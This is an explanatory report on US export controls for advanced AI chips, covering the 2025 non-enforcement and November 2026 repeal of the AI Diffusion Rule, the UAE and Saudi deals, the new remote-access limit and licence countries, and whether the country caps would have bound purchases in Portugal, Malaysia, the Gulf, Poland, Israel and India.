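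A press release gives an exporter less protection than a regulation does. The US law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted that the government has five years to act on a violation of export law. For a shipment made in June 2025, that period lasts until June 2030, almost a year and a half into the next presidential term. General Prohibition 10, which BIS had invoked against Huawei's chips, could extend liability to companies that later bought, financed or serviced the exported chips. An accused exporter could argue that it had relied on the government's announcement, which is a good defence, but Pillsbury still advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the AI Diffusion Rule.

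The status of the permissions the rule had created was also unclear. A supplier that used the low-volume exemption to send 100 chips to a Saudi hospital would have been relying on a rule that BIS treated as no longer in effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes similar doubt about provisions that repeated earlier BIS guidance.

BIS gave little indication of how the uncertainty would end. In the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, it wrote that it would rescind "portions" of the rule and create a more streamlined framework. The draft it withdrew from White House review in March 2026 was called "AI Action Plan Implementation", according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Exporters therefore had no replacement in sight a year after the announcement.

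### Senator Warren asks about the press release

On 19 November 2025, Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. This 1996 law requires agencies to submit new rules to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rules take effect. Congress can then use a special procedure to strike them down. The Commerce Department had not submitted its press release.

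GAO answered on 12 May 2026 that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, because the department had not taken the steps needed to repeal a regulation. It found that the order not to enforce, made in the same announcement, was final. That order applied to every company the rule covered, governed future conduct and changed the department's policy, so it met the legal definition of a rule.

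The Commerce Department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. It cited an earlier GAO decision about a Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who crossed the border illegally. GAO had exempted that policy from the Act because it changed how prosecutors used their resources without changing people's legal duties. In GAO's view, the chip announcement did suspend legal duties in practice, because companies no longer had to get licences, file reports or meet the conditions for exceptions.

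That distinction is imperfect, since the text of the AI Diffusion Rule had not changed either. GAO also discussed a 2024 decision about student loans, which is a better comparison. The Education Department had suspended some penalties for missed payments for 12 months, but borrowers still owed the money, interest kept building up and the penalties were due to return. BIS set no date for enforcement to resume and planned to abolish the obligations altogether. The Commerce Department also weakened its case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", because the exemption it wanted covers only internal procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders.

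The decision meant that the department should have sent the announcement to Congress before putting it into effect. It did not make BIS enforce the rule, and BIS still did not enforce it. Congress was unlikely to strike down the announcement, because a resolution to do so would have needed Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Exporters were left with a rule that was legally in force and an exemption that, on Pillsbury's reading, had no valid legal basis.

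### What BIS removed in November 2026

On 16 November 2026, BIS released the regulation that ended the rule. Morrison Foerster confirms that it was published and took effect on 19 November. The regulation mainly concerns remote access to chips and adds licence requirements for several countries. Like the AI Diffusion Rule, it is an interim final rule, so the removal took effect before the public could comment.

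Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, list the main deletions:

- the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, which BIS replaced with narrower controls
- the country tiers and their caps, including the supplement that named the Tier 1 partners
- the licence exception for Tier 1 companies
- the low-volume exemption
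- universal and national authorisation for data centres
- the control on model weights, along with its foreign direct product rule, its definition of the term and a warning to exporters about suspicious training of models

BIS kept some of the rule, as its 2025 agenda had suggested. It retained the manufacturing exception and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips. Chips made abroad can therefore remain subject to US export law even if the buyer no longer needs a licence.

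BIS's new regulation also abolished an option that predated the AI Diffusion Rule. Data centres had been able to apply to the validated end user programme since October 2024, and they no longer can. The general programme remains, National Law Review reports.

For most buyers in Poland or Israel, the repeal changed nothing in practice, because BIS had not been enforcing the caps. The text of the regulations now matched what BIS had told exporters. The five-year period for penalizing earlier shipments still runs in principle, but BIS would struggle to justify punishing a company for breaking a rule the agency had publicly promised not to enforce.

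## What replaced the tiers?

The Trump administration took 18 months to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. Meanwhile, it tried other ways of deciding who could have American chips. It made deals with two Gulf governments, set up a programme to promote exports, allowed some sales to China, and drafted and then dropped a new worldwide rule. The controls it issued in November 2026 set no national caps, but they still treat some countries much better than others.

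### Gulf chips for American data centres

Trump announced the first deal in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, two days after BIS stopped enforcing the rule. G42 would build a 5 GW AI campus in the United Arab Emirates, and American cloud companies would use part of it. In return, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. It also agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to protect the technology against diversion.

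The matching condition has a precedent in the AI Diffusion Rule. If Emirati investors pay for at least one gigawatt in the United States for every gigawatt in the UAE, at least half of the combined capacity will be in the United States. BIS had set the same minimum for US companies with universal authorisation, but under the deal a foreign government arranges and pays for the US half.

Saudi Arabia negotiated for longer and signed a "Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership" with the United States in November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington. The White House announced at the same time that Saudi Arabia had raised its promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. That promise covered the whole economy, so the bargain was looser than the Emirati one. The Commerce Department then approved equal quantities of chips for G42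 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements.

Few other capped countries could have accepted such terms. Poland was seeking EU support for a single gigafactory, so it could hardly have offered to finance another in Texas. The deals also mixed security with money, as some European critics of the caps had feared, because a government's ability to invest is weak evidence of whether chips in its country will end up in China.

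### An export programme without tiers

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can propose packages for foreign customers. A package has to include chips and servers, systems for handling data, AI models, security measures and applications for a field such as health care or farming. The companies name the countries they want to sell to, and the government can provide loans, guarantees and diplomatic help for the packages it selects.

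The programme shares the AI Diffusion Rule's aim of tying other countries to American technology. BIS tried to do this by rewarding companies that met its security conditions. The executive order relies instead on subsidised finance and has no caps or country groups.

Companies in the programme still have to comply with export controls, so chips in a package for Saudi Arabia need a licence, while chips in a package for Poland do not. The programme could help a Polish or Indian buyer pay for American equipment, but neither had trouble getting permission to buy it after May 2025.

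### H200s for China

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and its competitor AMD could sell the MI325X, if the US government received a 25 per cent fee. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added the change to the regulations on 15 January 2026, exactly a year after the AI Diffusion Rule was published. Officials had previously reviewed such sales with a presumption of denial. The law firm Pillsbury explains that they now review them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the speed at which it reads and writes data, below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

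The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, but more and faster memory. A GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, nearly three times the limit, so the newest chips remained off limits.

Exporters must also have the chips tested in the United States and certify that American customers will not go short. China may receive at most half as much of a product as US customers do. If Nvidia sold 200,000 H200s in the United States, for example, it could apply to send up to 100,000 to China. That is as much computing power as the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed two capped countries combined over three years.

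China still ranked lowest, since its companies needed a licence and Polish companies did not. But the policy was hard to reconcile with the reason for the caps. BIS had capped Poland partly because a few of its chips might reach China, and a year later it was prepared to license similar chips directly to Chinese buyers.

### The draft graded by size

In early 2026 US officials drafted another worldwide rule, in which the requirements depended on the size of the purchase. The requirements would have been lightest for orders of up to 1,000 GB300s, heavier for mid-sized orders, and heaviest for orders of 200,000 or more.

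Converted into the units of the AI Diffusion Rule, both thresholds were generous:

1,000 GB300s × 60,000 TPP = 60 million TPP

200,000 GB300s × 60,000 TPP = 12,000 million TPP

The lower threshold was more than twice what the low-volume exemption allowed one buyer per year. The upper threshold was about 15 times the allocation for a country, and more than twice what a company with national authorisation could have installed in that country by 2027.

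Grading by size would have met two of the main objections to the tiers. Portugal and Spain would have faced the same thresholds, and dozens of medium-sized buyers would not have had to share one national total. The draft also better addressed the worry about frontier training, which depends on how many chips one operator can use together. Poland would still have had a problem, because its planned gigafactory, with 75,000 GB300s, would have fallen in the middle band and might have required the government-to-government guarantees that Rzeczpospolita had reported.

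BIS withdrew the draft in March, so apart from the country-by-country deals, the controls of 2023 remained the working system.

### The UAE moves up

In July 2026 BIS removed the UAE from two country groups that face extra export restrictions, one on chemical and biological items and the other on missile technology, and added it to Country Group A:5, a list of close partners. That group already included Poland and India, but it does not include Israel or Saudi Arabia. Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, points out that the UAE is the only member of the group outside the multilateral export-control regimes.

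The other members of the group can buy advanced chips without a licence, but BIS kept the licence requirement for the UAE and exempted only recipients it named. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists them:

- government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries
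- G42 and its cloud computing company Core42, until 6 April 2027

G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by that date or apply again to keep their approval. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS also intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company.

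BIS never told Poland why it was in Tier 2, but it did give reasons for promoting the UAE. Some concern diversion. BIS describes the UAE as a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade, and has an export control officer there who works with local authorities. Other reasons have little to do with whether the UAE can be trusted with chips. BIS cites the UAE's role in the US campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, its position as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, and Emirati investments in the United States worth more than $1 trillion.

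The named list suggests that BIS did not fully trust the country's controls. If Emirati enforcement were as good as described in the notice, a hospital in Dubai, like one in Lisbon, would not need a licence. BIS vetted particular companies and gave the country a higher formal rank, but for chips the vetting matters more than the rank.

### A limit on who uses the data centre

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which removed the AI Diffusion Rule, deals mainly with remote access by Chinese companies, which the caps had not covered. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it gives, or will give, companies from China and other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The limit also covers subsidiaries in other countries, such as Singapore, if their ultimate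 parent is Chinese.

In familiar chips, the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GB300s

At 1.4 kilowatts each, 760 H100s need about 1 MW. ByteDance planned to lease 628 MW in Malaysia, hundreds of times as much.

The law firm WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and notes that the 2025 low-volume exemption was more than twice as large. That comparison can mislead, because the exemption limited everything one buyer could receive, while the new threshold covers only computing power used by companies from embargoed countries. The threshold does not affect a Polish data centre with 100,000 chips and no such customers.

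A low threshold makes sense if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training good models, even ones below the frontier. At the rate used earlier for a large training run, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which BIS had begun to control model weights. But DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which impressed many specialists in December 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. That would take 760 of those chips about five months.

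BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between sites that work as one system. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. It could use those chips to run models that answer users' questions, but would find it hard to combine them for one training run, which needs fast connections between the chips.

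The control also covers indirect use. Holland & Knight explains that a licence may be needed when a customer from another country trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. Suppliers must therefore find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use.

Chips can come under the rule after they are installed. If a data centre in Warsaw takes on a large Chinese customer in 2028, BIS treats the new use as a transfer of the chips within Poland, which needs a licence even if the operator had no part in importing them. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

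BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose products or videos to show a user, if the supplier reports the arrangement. This could help a company like ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations. But the exemption does not cover systems that generate text, images or other content. Its terms are also unclear. The law firm Katten noted in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the preamble gives operators serving recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence.

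Permission to rent chips is still easier to get than permission to buy them. BIS will review applications to serve Chinese customers case by case, while direct sales of the newest chips to China still face a presumption of denial. On paper, a Chinese company has a better chance of using 1,000 GB300s in Malaysia than of importing them, although BIS has not explained what would persuade it to approve either.

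### Can BIS regulate a rental?

For years BIS had told companies that renting out computing power was not an export, since the customer receives no goods, software or technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion that BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Ryan Fedasiuk, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, recalls in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that the Commerce Department considered controlling such rentals in the mid-2000s, but its legal office decided that the department lacked the authority.

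BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote use but has not become law. WilmerHale therefore questions whether existing law supports every part of the regulation.

BIS's case is strongest for new shipments. Export law has long let BIS require a licence because of what a buyer will do with the goods, and BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". The case is weaker when the chips have been in the same building for two years and only the customer changes. The chips do not move and may not change owner, so calling this a transfer stretches the usual meaning of the word.

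In the regulation, BIS also says that exporters already needed a licence if a Chinese company was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, meaning it used more than half of the computing power. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's statements about earlier data centres as "significant but contestable". A company that had relied on the old advice about rentals would have a reasonable defence, but it might be reluctant to use it against the agency that licenses its chips.

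Unusually, BIS (2026) credited the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which had also ordered the work. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). WilmerHale reads the announcement as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

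One reason for the timing was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). At about $23,500 per H100, that would pay for some 200,000 chips, four times the cap Malaysia would have had. US officials suspected the company of passing chips to China, which it denies. In the autumn of 2026 the case became a scandal over which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job. Fedasiuk thinks this made the government much more willing to act, though officials had been considering whether to control remote use for years.

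### Five countries that now need licences

The second main part of the regulation ranks countries directly. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This raises the number of countries where the requirement covers every buyer from about 40 to about 45, The Legal 500 reports.

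Fedasiuk gives more specific reasons. He describes the four Southeast Asian countries as major hubs for chips bound for China or rented by Chinese developers. Megaspeed is based in Singapore, and the White House had said that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on GB300 servers in Thailand. He finds Brazil harder to explain, but points to its large data centre industry and weaker rules on disclosing who owns a business.

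The list seems to have changed late. The Tech Portal notes that an earlier report had also named Norway and South Africa, which are not among the five. Norway had been one of the 18 Tier 1 partners, so some officials may have considered departing much further from the 2025 ranking.

BIS has set no cap for the five countries and will judge applications case by case. It will consider the effect on US national security, how well the country's export controls work and how closely the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review (2026). These criteria are more useful to a government than those of 2025, because Malaysia, for example, can see what to improve. But a data centre company cannot improve its country's customs service, and BIS has not published a standard for how much improvement is enough.

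Exporters need no licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but they must send BIS a monthly report listing the product, quantity, TPP, destination and parties involved. The AI Diffusion Rule had also favoured American cloud companies, but on stricter terms. Oracle, for example, can now build in Malaysia without the rule's 7 per cent limit.

Nothing has replaced the low-volume exemption for small local buyers. If a hospital in Kuala Lumpur wants 100 H100s, its supplier now has to apply for a licence. A local company that wants 100,000 chips may be better off than under the cap if officials approve the order, but it can no longer work out from a published number how many chips it is allowed.

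The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also warns that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and says the consequences could include import restrictions, new licence requirements and "downgrading the country's status". In May 2025, BIS had criticised the Biden administration for "downgrading" dozens of countries.

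### The UAE provision and Israel's chip designers

The November regulation has a separate provision for the UAE. Holland & Knight counts it as a new licence requirement, while The Legal 500 describes it as preserving the favourable treatment of July. Both are right, because the UAE requirement had been based on a worldwide one, and BIS had to restate it when it removed the worldwide requirement. The named recipients still need no licence. For everyone else in the UAE, officials presume approval, which is more favourable than the case-by-case review that Malaysian buyers face.

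The named recipients still have to obey the limit on remote access. G42, for example, would not be exempt if it rented more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company.

Israel fared worse under a less noticed part of the regulation, which covers companies that design chips and have them made elsewhere. Since January 2025 BIS has presumed that most advanced chips leaving a factory are meant for data centres, to stop Chinese designers from having such chips made in Taiwan under false descriptions. Designers with "approved" or "authorised" status face less strict rules. The new regulation requires factories and packaging companies to get a licence before they ship certain data centre chips to any destination for a designer with neither status.

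Companies headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorised designers, because the status is open only to designers from two country groups and Taiwan. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli companies that do not already have approved status. The UAE has belonged to one of the two groups since July, so by this description a designer based in Abu Dhabi meets the location requirement. Excluding Israel but not the UAE is odd, given how much of Nvidia's networking equipment comes from Israeli engineers.

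Those engineers work for an American company, so the headquarters test does not exclude their employer. The burden falls mainly on independent Israeli firms and start-ups. An Israeli buyer of finished chips, like a Polish one, needs no licence.

### Malaysia promises to comply

Malaysia had the most to lose in Southeast Asia, according to the Malaysian bank CIMB. Before the rule, industry insiders estimated that about half of the country's 1.4 GW of data centre capacity served the Chinese market, The Straits Times reported in *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Nvidia had required its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49 per cent of their business, which would have kept them just under the 50 per cent at which BIS said a licence was already required.

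On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Malaysia was seeking clarification from Washington. The government planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once it officially received the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). A week later Amir Hamzah Azizan, the second finance minister, told Bloomberg TV, "We will comply". He expected the two sides to find common ground and played down the damage because Western companies dominate the largest data centres in Malaysia and use them mostly for their own needs.

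CIMB's estimate partly supports him. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* describes the bank's worst case, in which data centres are disrupted for six months and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. Economic growth in 2027 would then be 0.19 percentage points lower. That is a small loss for an economy that grew 5.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, but it would fall on a few companies. YTL Power, whose data centre business is one of Nvidia's partners, lost an eighth of its market value in the week before the rule, as investors wondered how much it depended on Megaspeed.

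On 1 December, Johari asked the United States for a list of companies importing Nvidia's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysia requires a permit for American AI chips leaving the country but not for those coming in, and it does not make data centres disclose their customers. Malaysian officials could therefore check a declared export, but they had no record that would show whether chips had gone missing.

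Johari's request gives some support to BIS's complaint about diversion. It also shows a weakness in the American approach, because BIS will judge Malaysian applications partly by how well Malaysia enforces its controls, while Washington has the best information about who has the chips. Singapore's authorities made a similar complaint on 12 November, saying the United States had given them only limited information or help when they investigated Megaspeed and other companies in 2025.

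Johari also told data centre companies to go ahead with their projects, because the restrictions affected only the most advanced American chips. That may be too reassuring, since the regulation covers even the H100 and data centres built for AI have few good substitutes for such chips.

Nvidia had lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States, The Tech Portal reports. Its reasoning resembles its case against the caps, since Chinese customers who cannot rent Nvidia chips have more reason to use Huawei's. But the new limit does not affect ordinary Malaysian, Polish and Indian demand for Nvidia chips, except where a destination licence applies, so the company has less to lose than it had in 2025. Four days before BIS released the rule, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity in overseas data centres.

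### Five buyers, then and now

The table compares what a local company ordering advanced chips would have faced under the AI Diffusion Rule with what it faces in December 2026. The comparison applies to companies that have no parent in an embargoed country and do not rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

| Buyer in | Under the 2025 rule, if BIS had enforced it | In December 2026 |
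|---|---|---|
| Poland | No licence for up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year; beyond that, a share of the national cap of 50,000, or national authorisation | No licence and no cap |
| India | The same | No licence and no cap |
| Israel | The same | No licence and no cap; Israeli chip designers cannot get authorised status |
| Malaysia | The same | A licence for almost any order, judged case by case; no published cap |
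| UAE | The same | No licence for named recipients, including G42 and Core42 until April 2027; presumption of approval for others |

Country ranking has therefore changed form. Under the 2025 rule, all five buyers had the same terms, which differed from those of the 18 partners. That difference is gone, so a Polish company can buy chips on the same terms as a German one. Well over a hundred formerly capped countries have no country-specific licence requirement, so the ranking their governments complained about has, in practice, ended for them.

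The five buyers no longer have equal terms. Malaysia now has worse terms than Poland for a reason BIS has stated, and the evidence of diversion in Malaysia is much stronger than anything BIS published about Poland in 2025. The UAE's terms owe more to negotiation. In January 2025 it and Saudi Arabia needed licences on similar terms, but only the UAE has since gained a list of companies that can buy without one. Its investment, military help and work on export controls all contributed, but BIS has not said how much each counted.

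The lowest group has also changed. Katten's list of embargoed countries includes Yemen, whose place in Tier 2 had annoyed Israeli politicians, but not Cyprus, which had been the only EU member in Tier 3.

A company's nationality also matters, as it did in 2025. In Malaysia, an American cloud company can import chips that a local competitor has to apply for, and a Chinese customer can trigger a licence requirement in any country, including former Tier 1 countries. The new system restricts far fewer buyers than the caps would have, but it is harder to predict because the government can add a country to the licence list without first consulting the public or that country.

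## Would the caps have held these countries back?

Officials in Poland and Israel thought 50,000 H100-equivalents was far more than their countries needed, while developers in Malaysia and India planned projects that needed many times that number. Nobody could know in early 2025 whether the cap was too low, because that depended on what companies would buy over the next three years. Nearly two of those years have now passed without caps, so purchases over that time offer a rough test. Installed chips are the best evidence, since an export licence only permits a purchase and an announced data centre may never open.

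### One building in Portugal

In October 2025 Start Campus, which is building a data centre complex at Sines on the Portuguese coast, announced that the British cloud company Nscale would install 12,600 Nvidia GB300s there for Microsoft. Sábado's *Sines vai receber mais 66 mil "chips" da Nvidia* reports that the first chips arrived in February 2026 and that the order fills the first building. In May, ECO's *Data center da Start Campus em Sines vai receber mais 66 mil* (2026) still described the installation as under way. By July, Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* listed the site as operational.

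A GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, so the building's share of Portugal's allocation would have been:

12,600 × 60,000 = 756 million TPP

756 ÷ 790 = 96 per cent

The remaining 34 million TPP would have allowed the rest of the country about 570 more GB300s until the end of 2027. Early in 2025, the director of the centre that runs Portugal's national supercomputer expected that a purchase of 1,000 H100s would make the news. The Sines building holds nearly 48 times as much computing power, measured in TPP, as 1,000 H100s.

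Epoch AI puts the building at only 32,000 H100-equivalents, because it compares chips by their 8-bit operations. BIS counts a chip at whichever precision gives the highest score. For most chips this makes little difference, but the GB300 is unusually fast with 4-bit numbers:

5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second: 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 TPP

15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second: 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 TPP

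By the lower score, the building would have used 64 per cent of the allocation. Epoch AI's estimates for other countries also use 8-bit operations, so converting them at the H100's 15,832 TPP gives a minimum. If all the chips are GB300s, the true figure is about one and a half times that minimum.

### Who owns the Sines chips

None of these chips would have counted against Portugal's allocation if their owner had universal authorisation. Nscale has its headquarters in London, so it could have applied, but it could have placed only 7 per cent of its computing power in Portugal. To install 12,600 GB300s there, it would have needed the equivalent of:

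12,600 ÷ 0.07 = 180,000 GB300s worldwide

Nscale was probably far short of that in early 2026. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* lists 30 MW of existing capacity at Glomfjord in Norway, about as much power as the Sines building uses. Nscale's largest planned site, in Texas, will not start receiving its 104,000 chips until the third quarter of 2027.

Microsoft could easily have met the 7 per cent limit. It would have needed about 682,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, and its Atlanta data centre alone has about 769,000, according to Epoch AI. But Microsoft would have had to own and run the chips itself instead of renting them from Nscale. Nscale's other option was national authorisation, which in early 2026 would have allowed it 1,899 million TPP in Portugal, more than twice what it needed.

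The first building could therefore have opened under the caps. It would even have fitted within Portugal's allocation on an ordinary licence, though it would have left almost nothing for the next Portuguese applicant. CSIS had valued a full allocation of H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that the Sines building and its equipment cost $1.3 billion. A country's three-year allocation was therefore worth about one such building, but ECO reports that Microsoft has promised to invest more than $10 billion at the site.

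The second building would have been much harder to fit under the caps. Nscale (2026) has agreed to supply Microsoft with more than 66,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips there, starting in late 2027. Epoch AI projects that the two buildings will then hold 472,000 H100-equivalents, which is at least nine times Portugal's allocation and more than the 320,000 that one company could have installed under national authorisation. Under universal authorisation, the owner would have needed about 6.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide to install that many in Portugal. Microsoft might have 6.7 million by then, but Nscale almost certainly will not.

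### Malaysia passed the cap at one site

Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* describes a single campus in the Malaysian state of Johor that had about 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, 282,000 in January 2026 and 584,000 in October 2026. BIS would not have counted the chips delivered before 2025, which leaves:

584,000 − 34,000 = 550,000 H100-equivalents

550,000 × 15,832 ≈ 8,700 million TPP

That is 11 country allocations at one campus. The October figure is partly a forecast, because Epoch AI assumed that four buildings it had seen nearly finished in April would be full six months later. The January figure has better support, because Epoch AI based it on satellite images of finished buildings and on the power that DayOne, the operator, had reported in service. The chips added by January come to about five allocations.

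Both figures are estimates, not counts of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers use images, permits and company statements to estimate a site's power, and then the computing power the site could support. A half-empty building could look much like a full one from above. But the January estimate would have to be five times too high for the new chips to fit within Malaysia's allocation.

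The rule would probably have blocked or shrunk this campus, though Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips. American cloud companies could have installed some of them under universal authorisation, and several companies with national authorisation could have shared the campus. A single company with national authorisation would have been limited to 120,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026 and 270,000 at the end of the year. It would also have had to give US officials a list of its customers, and DayOne had leased much of its planned Malaysian capacity to ByteDance.

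Malaysian businesses might not have lost much computing power of their own. A policy paper from the think tank ISIS Malaysia describes the new AI data centres as foreign-owned and argues that their rapid growth conflicts with the national policy of prioritising domestic digital transformation. The country would mainly have lost construction work, rents and tax revenue.

### Licences and unfinished buildings in the Gulf

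The gap between announcements and installed chips is widest in the United Arab Emirates. The deal announced in May 2025 would let the country import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, Egan reports. If those were GB300s, each year's imports would equal 38 country allocations. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, later reports of the export agreements suggest 100,000 a year for G42, for the American company Oracle, or for both.

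The quantity the United States licensed in November 2025 was smaller again. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* gives it as up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain, the Saudi company, and G42 received permission for the same amount. For each country, that comes to:

35,000 × 60,000 = 2,100 million TPP

This is 2.7 times the standard allocation, and more than even a doubled one.

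On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that the main Emirati site, a campus in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, had no working AI chips. It expected the first two buildings to open in December with about 253,000 H100-equivalents, or at least five allocations. But its latest satellite image was a year old, and a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, was running more than a year late. For the first 18 months after the caps disappeared, the campus had no finished buildings for the chips.

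With national authorisation, G42, the likely owner of the Abu Dhabi chips, could have installed up to 270,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. The first phase might just have fitted within that limit, but if the chips are all GB300s, their higher TPP would have put the first phase over it. Epoch AI projects about 2 million H100-equivalents for early 2028, more than six times the last limit BIS set for a single company.

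Saudi Arabia has also announced plans for far more chips than it has permission to buy. Capacity reported that Humain initially had local approval for 18,000 Nvidia chips but still needed US approval. In the week of the licence for 35,000 chips, Humain announced plans for 600,000, only some of which would be in Saudi Arabia. There appears to be no public count of the chips it has installed.

The American AI company xAI announced a data centre of at least 500 MW with Humain that same week, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*. At the density of the Sines building, it would hold about 485,000 H100-equivalents. If xAI owned all the chips, it would have needed 6.9 million worldwide to stay within the 7 per cent limit. Its Colossus 2 site in Memphis, the largest AI data centre Epoch AI knows of, has fewer than 1.5 million. American ownership would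 have kept a project of this size out of the country allocation, but would not alone have made it legal under the rule.

### Poland, Israel and India

There appears to be no comparable public count of the chips that Poland, Israel or India has bought since May 2025, so their position has to be judged from older figures and plans.

Poland had about 5,000 advanced GPUs at the start of 2025. To reach the cap by the end of 2027, Polish buyers would have needed to import more than 13,000 GB300s on ordinary licences. The gigafactory Poland hopes to host would need far more than that, but it could not open before 2028. Polish purchases would therefore probably have stayed below the cap for as long as BIS had set one.

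Israel's position was less comfortable than its officials believed. The figures they gave parliament imply purchases of at least 5,000 chips a year, which would have fitted easily within the allocation if the chips were H100s. If Israel bought the same number of GB300s instead, the total over three years would be:

5,000 × 60,000 × 3 = 900 million TPP

This is more than the allocation, but licensed purchases would have been lower because buyers did not all switch to GB300s at the start of 2025 and each could have received about 450 a year under the low-volume exemption. Israel would probably have stayed below the cap, but not by the wide margin its officials described.

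The roughly 10,000 GPUs in India's government programme would have fitted within the allocation even if all of them had been GB300s. Whether India as a whole would have stayed under the cap depends on how much of their planned capacity Reliance and other Indian companies fill before the end of 2027. If Reliance filled even a small part of its proposed 3 GW campus with chips it owned, India would exceed the cap.

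### Where the caps would have applied

| Country | Best figure for new chips | Million TPP | Compared with the allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 248,000 H100-equivalents at one campus by January 2026, estimated | At least 3,900 | 5 times |
| UAE | 35,000 GB300s, licensed | 2,100 | 2.7 times |
| Saudi Arabia | 35,000 GB300s, licensed | 2,100 | 2.7 times |
| Portugal | 12,600 GB300s, installed | 756 | 96 per cent |
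| Poland | No public count | Unknown | Probably well below |
| Israel | No public count | Unknown | Probably below |
| India | No public count | Unknown | Depends on Indian-owned sites |

Malaysia would have exceeded the cap unless authorised companies owned most of the chips at the Johor campus. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would have exceeded it because their own companies were buying the chips. An American company with universal authorisation could have installed the same 35,000 GB300s in either country without using the country's allocation, provided the company had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents worldwide. India's own companies would also take it over the cap if they carry out their plans. Portugal is just below the cap and would exceed it in late 2027 if Nscale completes the second building and owns the chips.

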